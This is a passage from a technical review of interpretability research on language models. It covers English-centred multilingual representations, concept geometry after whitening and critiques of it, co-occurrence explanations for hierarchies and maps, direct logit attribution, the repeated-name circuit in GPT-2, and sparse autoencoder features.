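Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards a topic by adding a direction computed from example sentences. For a French sentence about animals, for instance, they could compute the direction from English or French examples. English directions generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that directions from all languages would work about equally well if the models' representation space were language-neutral.

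Unlike the readout results, this one can't come from the length or position of English rows in the unembedding matrix, because the method doesn't use those rows to find the directions. It is therefore the best evidence here that the hidden vectors themselves favour English. But a model that knows English best may also produce cleaner directions from English sentences, and these would steer better even if the concept were language-neutral.

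### Swapping "big" for "long"

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). At intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the correct answer, 大. When they replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 ("long").

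The model responded in Chinese, so the edit did more than make it output an English word. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) also reports that intervening through a model's main language, usually English, predictably changes its behaviour.

Nanda finds the multilingual results only mildly interesting and worries that they may be spurious. Besides the possible difference in row length, Nanda expects an English token and its translation to have similar output vectors that differ mostly by a language direction. In that case, "big" and "long" would differ in about the same way as 大 and 长, so the English swap and the Chinese swap could be almost the same edit, as with the swaps of France and Paris. The experiment would then succeed even if the model represented size without using English.

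Real output vectors won't match this pattern exactly, so the English and Chinese swaps may still have different effects. Comparing those effects at each layer would test whether English matters. If the English swap worked earlier or more reliably, that would suggest the model represents the opposite of "small" in a form closer to English. Gurnee and colleagues compared the timing of swaps for questions with an intermediate fact, but that comparison doesn't settle whether an intermediate concept is represented in English.

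Despite these reservations, Nanda thinks the evidence as a whole suggests the model represents things in English by default, and he expects Chinese models to use a mix of Chinese and English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) contains a hint of this. Its logit lens readouts from Qwen-3, a Chinese model, included many Chinese tokens before shifting towards English. The paper treats these readouts as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

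### English words or shared concepts?

If a model translates through English words, it should sometimes lose distinctions that English doesn't make. French has "rive" for the side of a river and "banque" for a financial institution, but English uses "bank" for both. A model that passed through the English word alone might translate "rive" with the Chinese word for a financial bank, while one that used a shared concept could keep the two meanings apart. Frequent mistakes of this kind would be strong evidence that the model translates through English words.

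The existing evidence suggests that multilingual models use shared concepts that lie nearer to English tokens than to those of other languages. Patching experiments support the claim that the concepts are shared, and they don't rely on a vocabulary readout. The bias towards English is less certain. Schut and colleagues' steering results suggest that some of it is in the hidden vectors, but the unembedding matrix could still produce much of the bias seen through the lens. A bias in the lens alone would not explain why English directions steer better or why LLM-jp's readouts change with the output language.

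## Concept directions: whitening, random baselines and word co-occurrence

The linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent concepts as directions. For example, the output vectors for "flower" and "花" would share a part for meaning and differ in the part for language. To look for such directions, researchers can subtract the output vector for "king" from the one for "queen", subtract the one for "actor" from the one for "actress", and check whether the two differences are parallel.

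Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, turned this into a definition. A direction represents the concept male–female if the difference between the output vectors of every such pair is a positive multiple of it. This direction also acts as a linear probe that needs no training. If $z$ is the normalized final hidden vector, the softmax gives

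$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})}=(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})\cdot z.$$

It also avoids the correlations that a trained probe can pick up. For example, a probe for French might partly detect men if French texts were more often about men.

### Why angles between concepts need a rule

Comparing two concepts is harder. Suppose four words have the output vectors in the table below. The male–female direction is then (2, 0) and the English–French direction is (1, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.71.

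| Word | Output vector | Logit change after adding (2, 0) | Logit change after adding (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "king" | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "queen" | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| "roi" | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| "reine" | (3, 1) | 6 | 4 |

A change of basis can alter the cosine of 0.71 without altering any prediction, so training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary angle over another. The 0.71 alone therefore doesn't show that the model mixes up sex and language.

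Park and colleagues therefore proposed that the directions of causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as sex and language can in these four words. English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because one word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is any way of measuring angles that satisfies this rule.

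They estimate one from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the output vectors, counting every token in the vocabulary once:

$$\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b.$$

This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening, which replaces each row $u_v$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}(u_v-\bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the mean row. For the four words,

$$\Sigma=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

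Multiplying (1, 1) by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (0, 4), whose dot product with (2, 0) is zero. The two concepts are now perpendicular.

Whitening has two advantages. First, a change of basis that preserves the model's predictions also preserves $\langle a,b\rangle$, so the result no longer depends on arbitrary coordinates. Second, $\Sigma^{-1}a$ is a cleaner direction for changing the output. Adding the male–female direction (2, 0) to the hidden vector raises "queen" but also favours French words (see the table). Adding $\Sigma^{-1}(2,0)=(2,-2)$ raises the two female words equally and doesn't affect the odds between English and French.

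However, the zero cosine doesn't depend on these particular vectors. Any two directions $a$ and $b$ become perpendicular after whitening if the words lie at $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, because each combination then occurs exactly once. Removing "reine" from the vocabulary would change the cosine to 0.5. A right angle after whitening can therefore reflect how words are distributed across the combinations of two concepts.

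Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Because each token counts once, a rare fragment influences $\Sigma$ as much as "the" does. The theory also leaves one positive number free for each dimension. They set all of these numbers to 1 and say they have no principle for choosing among the alternatives.

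### Tests on 27 concepts

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts. Twenty-two came from a standard set of word analogies and four were pairs of languages. The last was frequent–infrequent, based on synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs.

For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how far the held-out pair's difference pointed along it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, real pairs aligned with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing–part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

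Tokenization limited the word lists. "Princess" is two tokens in Llama 2, so it has no single output vector. The tokens for the French words "est" and "bas" also form part of English words such as "estuary" and "basil". Park and colleagues say this added a lot of noise.

After whitening, most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, except within groups of related concepts such as verb forms. Ordinary cosines showed a similar pattern for most concepts in Llama 2, but the frequent–infrequent direction had a high cosine with many concepts that should be separable from it. Whitening reduced these cosines considerably. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened cosines reflected the concepts' meanings.

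This is good evidence that whitening removes some effects of word frequency. Unequal variance across directions is a likelier reason for ordinary cosines failing in Gemma than the one Park and colleagues suggest. They suggest that cosines fail because Gemma ties its input and output embeddings, which could make the origin of the output vectors meaningful. But every concept direction is a difference between output vectors, so moving the origin can't change it.

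The results for languages show that the pattern remaining after whitening is hard to interpret. English–French was strongly related to French–German but nearly perpendicular to German–Spanish. Suppose each language has its own component, and these components are perpendicular and equally long. Then English–French and French–German have a cosine of −0.5 because they share French with opposite signs, while English–French and German–Spanish have a cosine of 0 because they share no language. Languages with no special relationship to one another would therefore produce the same pattern. The pattern does suggest that different French words share a component, unless the two concepts involving French used many of the same French words.

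Park and colleagues also took 15 prompts that should end in "king", such as "Long live the", and added $\Sigma^{-1}a$ for male–female to the final hidden vector. The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed about the same. But the unembedding is the only step after this vector, so the softmax formula already determines how these odds change. The experiment therefore confirms the geometry of the output vectors but can't show how earlier layers choose between "king" and "queen".

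### From word pairs to hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "is an animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to these concepts. Adding the animal vector should make animals more likely without changing the odds of a mammal relative to a bird.

Under this requirement, all animal tokens must have the same dot product with the animal vector. If "dog" had a larger dot product than "cat", adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". All other tokens must have a dot product of zero with the vector once we choose a suitable origin. The requirement also gives each concept vector a length, so that it makes sense to add and subtract concept vectors.

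As an illustration, let the vectors be (1, 0, 0) for animal, (1, 1, 0) for mammal and (1, 0, 1) for bird. The mammal vector is not perpendicular to the animal vector, since it contains it. But what distinguishes mammals from animals in general is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. So is the difference between mammal and bird, (0, 1, −1). Park and colleagues prove relations of this kind for every level of a hierarchy:

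$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0,\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{bird}})=0.$$

They also describe a category as a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the vectors of its members. For example, the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish would be the corners of a tetrahedron.

To test this, they used whitened output vectors from Gemma and Llama 3 to estimate vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations. Conference slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compare the cosines between Gemma-2B's concept vectors with distances in the WordNet hierarchy and present the match as evidence that the vectors capture these relations.

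### Opposite emotions and invented categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each. Neither set should form such a hierarchy. They also analysed the animal categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. In each case, they found right angles or polytopes much like those for the animal categories in the trained model.

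A small example explains why. Imagine a model with six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, so that whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Now invent a category of "bleggs" containing a, b and c, and a category of "rubes" containing d, e and f. Divide the bleggs further, so that a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". If the token vectors have length 1, the concept vectors are

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}=\tfrac13(g_a+g_b+g_c),\qquad \ell_{\text{lant}}=g_a,\qquad \ell_{\text{nant}}=g_b.$$

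The predicted relations then hold exactly:

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0,\qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{nant}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0.$$

(Golechha and colleagues add the three token vectors instead of averaging them. The first result would then be 1 − 3 = −2. Averaging follows Park and colleagues' rule for the lengths and repairs the example.)

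These meaningless categories have the same geometry as animals and mammals. The relations hold because every lant is also a blegg, so each lant's token is included in the blegg average.

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in $n$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular when $n$ is large, because their cosines have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. The relations for invented categories should therefore still hold approximately.

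Whitening guarantees small cosines overall, even in a trained model. After whitening, the average squared length of a token vector is $n$. The average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, is also $n$. If the vectors are about equally long, the root-mean-square cosine must therefore be about $1/\sqrt n$. Training can change which tokens are related, but not this average, so a count of near-right angles is weak evidence about a model. It is more informative to look at which vectors are clearly *not* perpendicular, and whether a random matrix would give the same pattern.

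The polytopes are even less informative, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in thousands of dimensions almost never lie in one plane. Park and colleagues' theory also makes a stricter prediction, that the tokens of each category should cluster at that category's corner.

### The reply and its best control

Kiho Park, the first author of both papers, replied online that the emotions test measured the wrong quantity. The plot used a vector for sadness and one for all emotions, but none for joy. When Park estimated vectors for both emotions from the critics' word lists, sadness had a cosine of 0.2246 with joy and 0.6818 with the difference between sadness and joy. The second cosine would have to be near zero to match the plot's caption, so that objection fails.

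Golechha and colleagues had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but the two have a cosine similarity of 0.2246, about ten times the 0.022 expected from random vectors. The two emotions are therefore related in this space, as we would expect if the geometry comes from text, where people often discuss joy and sadness together.

Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added some. The first baseline paired each child concept with a randomly chosen parent, and the cosine between the parent and the difference between child and parent was no longer near zero. Park took this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the original near-zero cosines.

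In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues call this contrast largely trivial, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose all token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so that no token is related to any other. Let a parent contain 100 tokens and a child 30. If the parent contains all the child's tokens, the cosine is zero, as with bleggs and lants. If the parent is unrelated, the child's dot product with it is zero, and subtracting the parent leaves a cosine of

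$$-\sqrt{\frac{30}{30+100}}\approx-0.48.$$

The real and random parents differ greatly, although the vectors contain no meaning at all.

In the next baseline, the team shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. The right angles remained, which confirmed the role of this overlap. After the shuffle, a "mammal" category might contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", but its parent would still contain these three and others.

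They then weakened the overlap by estimating each concept from a separate sample of its words. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), which followed the same procedure, reports that each concept used its own random 70% of the words. The right angles disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained with the original ones.

This is the strongest part of the reply, and Lee and colleagues' assessment doesn't address it. For the result to survive, the words in the child's sample must share something with *different* words in the parent's sample. Unrelated vectors don't, and neither do shuffled ones. The control is less strict than it could be, though, as the same calculation shows:

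| Child's words that also appear in the parent's sample | Cosine expected from unrelated vectors |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| 70%, by chance | −0.18 |
| None | −0.48 |

With 70% samples, even unrelated vectors would give a value fairly close to zero. Estimating the parent and child from entirely different words would separate the two explanations better.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same transformed space to combine directions for separate attributes into a hierarchy.

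### How a hierarchy can come from word counts

Nava and Wyart argue that hierarchical structure in the output vectors comes from which words appear near each other in text, extending the approach that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues used to explain the circle of months. Even if the vectors do contain this structure, it need not come from anything the model computes about categories.

For two words with separate probabilities $P_i$ and $P_j$ and a probability $P_{ij}$ of occurring together, they compute

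$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

This is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. On average, Nava and Wyart found, the value falls with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. They fitted the formula

$$M_{ij}\approx1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d},$$

where $d$ is the number of steps, so each further step divides the value by about 3.4. For instance, "tree" is one step from "plant" and two from "organism", and it occurs more often with "plant".

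As with the months, simple word embeddings such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. For example, a tree might have "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Swapping the plant and animal branches leaves every distance the same, so we can choose the eigenvectors so that each one has either equal or opposite values on corresponding words in the two branches. The same holds for swapping "bird" with "fish".

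With the fitted formula, the largest eigenvalue is 3.47, and its eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The second eigenvector, with eigenvalue 2.71, has opposite signs for plants and animals. The next two, both with eigenvalue 1.80, separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". Broader distinctions therefore have larger eigenvalues. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for balanced trees with two branches at each split, provided the co-occurrence value is positive and falls with distance.

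They tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words from WordNet, using up to 5,000 trees for each top word. For each tree, they compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the formula with those of the actual similarity table. If the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of $k$ leading eigenvectors, the score is

$$g(k)=\frac1k\left\lVert U_k^\top V_k\right\rVert_F^2,$$

where the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ for random ones. As a baseline, they shuffled the vectors among the words.

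Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the theory much better than the shuffled ones did. In Gemma, the results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening can't have created this structure.

Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test of parents and children on artificial vectors, which they built from the fitted formula without a language model. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent in these vectors, as it was in Gemma. Shuffling the parents moved the cosines well away from zero in both cases.

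Lee and colleagues' criticism applies to the shuffled-parent baseline, because even unrelated vectors would show such a contrast. The eigenvector comparison is better evidence against the claim that the whole geometry is trivial, since shuffling the labels destroys the match while keeping the vectors and the tree. Nonsense categories may also give right angles, but there is no reason to expect them to reproduce this order of splits.

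The result weakens the case that models arrange concepts this way in order to control them separately. Nava and Wyart conclude that the arrangement may be useful for function but that function does not drive it. Their evidence shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce the arrangement in simple embeddings, but not that it is the only cause in Gemma, whose output vectors come from training a whole transformer to predict the next token. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover this training. They also left out ambiguous words and words that aren't a single token in Gemma. Training language models on text with altered co-occurrences, and checking whether the hierarchy changes as predicted, would test the cause more directly.

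### Analogies, months and maps

The same theory can explain the parallel differences with which Park and colleagues began. Nava and Wyart cite work by Korchinski and colleagues on words that have a few discrete attributes, such as sex. Suppose two words occur together more often if they share a sex and more often if they share a rank. Write each attribute as $s=\pm1$ for sex and $r=\pm1$ for rank, and let

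$$M_{ij}=\alpha s_is_j+\beta r_ir_j$$

with positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The vectors $(\sqrt\alpha\,s_i,\sqrt\beta\,r_i)$ have exactly these dot products. The step from "king" to "queen" changes only the first entry, and so does the step from "man" to "woman", so the two steps are identical.

Tests on static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context, support this only in part. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe vectors, which also come from co-occurrence counts, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies but less than 30% on the larger set from which Park and colleagues later took most of their concepts. These scores are not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' results, because an analogy counts as correct only if the right word is the nearest of all, whereas Park and colleagues tested only whether pairs aligned better than random ones. Still, the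 low score shows that co-occurrence vectors don't capture every such relation cleanly.

Co-occurrence also seems to affect which relations language models represent as directions. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer combinations such as company and chief executive.

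For attributes that vary continuously, the theory predicts curves and surfaces, such as a circle for the months of the year. Karkada and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the latitude and longitude of cities and predict a map.

Four towns at equal distances along a railway line show how a map can arise. Suppose a town's value in the co-occurrence table is 1 with itself, and halves with each further stop:

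$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14&\tfrac18\\ \tfrac12&1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac18&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries of the leading eigenvector have the same sign for every town. The second eigenvector is (2, 1, −1, −2), and its entries follow the towns' order along the line, although the table contains no coordinates. For cities spread over a country, two such eigenvectors can give each city's approximate east–west and north–south position.

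A probe that recovers latitude and longitude from a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has worked out where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark found such maps in Llama 2 and Pythia models. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the probes' performance improved up to about halfway through the network, so the first layer's static vectors don't contain everything that the later layers do. But many place names span several tokens, and the early layers may just be combining those tokens into a name. Comparing the probes with word vectors trained on whole names would show how much of the map could be recovered from text statistics alone.

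### What would show that a model uses the geometry?

GPT-2 shows that a model can have a neat geometry without using it for the obvious task. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in its hidden vectors. They then asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 answered no better than chance, while two larger models did much better:

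| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

To test whether the larger models use their circles, Engels and colleagues reduced the hidden vectors at the day's token to their five main directions and trained a probe to map each day's vector to that day's place on a circle. They then moved the vector to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire hidden vector. Since the rest of the vector held only averages, the position in the plane must have carried most of the information about the day.

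In Mistral, the team also used a plane found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild hidden vectors from a few active directions. The autoencoder was not given the days to arrange. Moving points in its plane still had an effect, though a somewhat smaller one, so the probe did not simply impose a circle on unrelated data. At layer 8, the average difference between the logits of the original and new answers was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe (more negative means a larger effect).

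These experiments show that the models use a day's position in this plane, but it is harder to establish whether they use the days' circular arrangement. If later layers had memorized a separate answer for each day, moving the vector from Monday's place to Thursday's would also produce Thursday's answer, whatever the order of the days.

Engels and colleagues tried points at other angles and distances from the centre, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is consistent with the model computing with the circle, but a simple classifier that divides the plane into one sector per day could give the same result. Stronger evidence would be a part of the model that adds two days to any day by rotating its point by a fixed angle. Researchers could estimate the rotation from six of the days and check whether it gives the right answer for the seventh.

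Context can also move the points. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. A static vector for "Monday" would be the same in both phrases, so the layers must have adjusted the position using the other words.

Nava and Wyart ran no comparable intervention for hierarchies. One test would be to take a middle-layer vector for "robin" and swap the part that separates birds from fish for its fish counterpart, leaving the shared animal part unchanged. If the model uses the hierarchy, it should then output that a robin has gills but still needs food. Equally large changes along random directions should not have this effect, nor should swaps between nonsense categories.

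## Circuits, neurons and sparse features read through tokens

Attention heads, neurons and sparse features write vectors to the residual stream, so researchers can score those vectors against tokens as they do hidden vectors. Claims such as "this head copies names" are often based partly on these scores.

### Splitting a logit among components

The final hidden vector is a sum of everything the components have added. A token's logit can therefore be split into one amount per component, except that the final normalization comes in between. Let $s$ be the standard deviation by which GPT-2's normalization divides, and $\gamma$ its learned scale. If we hold $s$ at its value from the actual run, a component that writes the vector $c$ contributes

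$$D_v(c)=\frac{u_v\cdot\left(\gamma\odot(c-\bar c)\right)}{s}$$

to the logit of token $v$. Here $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$, subtracted from each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adding these amounts for the starting vector and every component, plus the offset's contribution $u_v\cdot\beta$, gives exactly the token's logit. This method is direct logit attribution. Because it holds $s$ fixed, it gives almost no credit to the entropy neurons described earlier, which act by changing $s$.

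A single logit is a poor measure of a component's importance. If a head raises every token's logit by 4, it gets a credit of 4 for " Mary", although the softmax cancels the change. An offset shared by all the unembedding rows can produce such credit by itself. Subtracting the head's contribution to a rival token avoids this:

$$D_{\text{Mary}}(c)-D_{\text{John}}(c).$$

These differences, summed over all components and including the fixed contribution of $\beta$, equal the log odds of " Mary" over " John". A component's measured importance depends on which tokens are compared. A head that makes all names more likely than other words may be important to the output, but it contributes nothing to the difference between two names.

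### When a later head erases an earlier one

Logit differences don't solve another problem. Suppose head A adds 3 to the difference between " Mary" and " John", and head B, a few layers later, reads what A wrote and writes its negative. The other components contribute 2. Ignoring changes in the normalization, the results are:

| Run | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
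| Normal | +3 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| A removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B removed | +3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In the normal run, direct logit attribution gives head A a large positive score for " Mary" and head B a large negative one. But removing A changes nothing, because B then has nothing to erase. The two heads may have no role in choosing the name. For example, A's vector may carry information that only the layers between A and B use.

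*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. To check that these six heads were responding to the first head, the researchers subtracted its output from the information the six heads copy. After the third layer's attention, 91% of the vector remained, compared with 12% in the normal run.

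On random training text, the first head's credit and the erasing heads' credit correlated at −0.70. The researchers then looked for tokens whose unembedding rows point along the first head's output and wrote prompts that made those tokens the right answer. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers " bottom" to " top", and direct logit attribution credits the first head with some of this preference. But the head's credit stayed about the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text. Four other heads with high credit on these prompts lost much of that credit under the same test.

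The head's apparent support for " bottom" is therefore a vocabulary effect. The head writes in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about, and that direction lies close to the row for " bottom". Janiak and colleagues chose the tokens to produce this failure and studied one head in one small model, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. They recommend both intervening on the component and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would cancel a constant preference.

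### The circuit for repeated names

The best-known circuit in a language model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary", the name that appears only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. In this account, some heads detect that " John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from " John". The name movers then attend to " Mary" and copy it to the output.

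Some of the evidence comes from reading vectors through the unembedding matrix. A name mover's attention to a name correlates at above 0.81 with the dot product between the head's output and that name's row in the matrix. Wang and colleagues also computed a "copy score". They took the hidden vector at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and applied the final normalization and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, but less than 20% of the time for an average head. The comparison with other heads matters because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which makes it easy for a readout to return the current token.

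The rest of the evidence comes from patching. Wang and colleagues ran the model on a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names, then inserted one head's output from that run into the original run. To measure each head's direct effect on the logits, they kept the change from reaching the other heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, including the three name movers. Two heads had a large effect in the opposite direction, because they lower the logits of the names they attend to.

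This version of patching shares a weakness with direct logit attribution, since it doesn't let other heads respond. The name movers do directly favour the right answer in normal runs, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three and let the rest of the model adjust, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over.

Patching also supports parts of the account that no token list could show. Replacing the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers made the name movers attend more to " John", a result that doesn't involve the unembedding matrix. Changing the earlier heads' information about *where* the repeated name first appeared had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing which name was repeated, but not its position, had less than 8%. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass on a position,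 which is not a token in the vocabulary.

If the account is right that the model relies on repetition, repeating the correct name should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated " John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

Patching only some directions within a vector, instead of a head's whole output, can also create an illusion. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem and uses the name task as one of its examples.

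### What the template leaves out

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and used only names, places and objects that are single tokens. Over 100,000 examples, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The circuit alone reached 87% of that difference. The right name's average probability was only 49%, so roughly half of the probability went to other tokens, which the logit difference doesn't capture. Patching also misses them, because the original sentence and the one it is patched with both lead the model to expect a name, so the circuit explains which name the model chooses but not why it predicts a name at all.

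In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of this kind and counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the right name. The model succeeded on 92.5% of prompts with seven of the objects, such as "a drink" or "the ball", but on only 3 of 45 with "the keys". A likely reason is that "gave the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If so, the name circuit could be working perfectly on those prompts. An exact-match score would count " the" as a failure, but it wouldn't affect the difference between the two names' logits.

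GPT-2's offset $\beta$ favours some names over others on every prompt. Because names are assigned at random, each is the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so the preference cancels and word frequency doesn't skew the average. It doesn't cancel for a particular pair, where a rare name could be at a constant disadvantage against a common one.

The model would have to copy a name with several tokens one token at a time. If two names began with the same token, their logit difference at the first step would be zero by definition. The main experiments don't test multi-token names, so they don't establish whether the same heads handle them. The heads that detect repetition also respond to repeated tokens in random sequences, which suggests that they would at least respond to a repeated fragment of a name.

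### Reading weights as token lists

The copy score depends on a head's weights rather than its output on a particular sentence. Researchers also analyze neurons through their weights. Multiplying the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix gives a list of the tokens the neuron directly promotes. Mor Geva, Guy Dar and their colleagues developed this approach, and Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied it to the singular vectors of weight matrices. Many of the lists look coherent.

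But a coherent list can also come from a direction that means nothing, because related tokens have similar rows. Suppose all 50,257 of GPT-2's rows have the same length and we score them against a random direction. The top token will typically score about 4.2 standard deviations above average, and reaching the top ten takes about 3.54. If another row has cosine $\rho$ with the top token's row, its score has mean $4.2\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Its chance of also making the top ten is therefore roughly

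$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{3.54-4.2\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right).$$

This is about 20% for $\rho=0.7$, which might describe " December" and " January", about 5% for $\rho=0.5$, and 0.02% for an unrelated token. So if a random direction gives " December" a high score, a few more months may well score highly too, and someone reading the list might mistake the direction for a calendar neuron.

The appropriate control is to mix lists from real and random directions and have people or a model rate them without knowing which is which. Two related tests suggest that random directions would do worse, at least near the output. In one, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared learned features with 131,072 random directions by intervening on the model. The random directions had uninterpretable effects on the output, even in late layers. There, the effect of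 adding a direction should resemble its token list, so this is some evidence that whole lists from random directions are not usually coherent. It doesn't rule out lists in which three or four tokens belong together.

The other test, from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), measures how well a written explanation of a direction predicts which input text activates it. Individual coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to explain than random directions, but learned features were consistently easier, especially in early layers.

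### Sparse features that stand for one token

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a hidden vector as a constant plus a few active features, each with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i\ge0$:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Training minimizes the average error over a large body of text while keeping most activations at zero, so common tokens strongly influence which features it produces. A feature that reduces the error by 1 unit on each occurrence of a token that appears 10,000 times lowers the average more than one that reduces it by 50 units on each occurrence of a token that appears 100 times.

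Moghadasi and Ghaderi found such a feature by examining the failures on "the keys". They compared all 24,576 features of an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small between failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most had an automatic label about encryption and security keys, but it barely activated unless the object was "the keys". Someone who saw only the label and the size of the difference might conclude that the concept of cryptography disrupts the name task.

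Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this and found little support for it. Removing the feature should have raised accuracy on the "keys" prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier predicted failures about as well from the raw hidden vector as from the 100 features that differed most (0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is chance). When they generated new sets of prompts with different random seeds, the failures on "the keys" remained, but this feature ranked first in only one of five sets.

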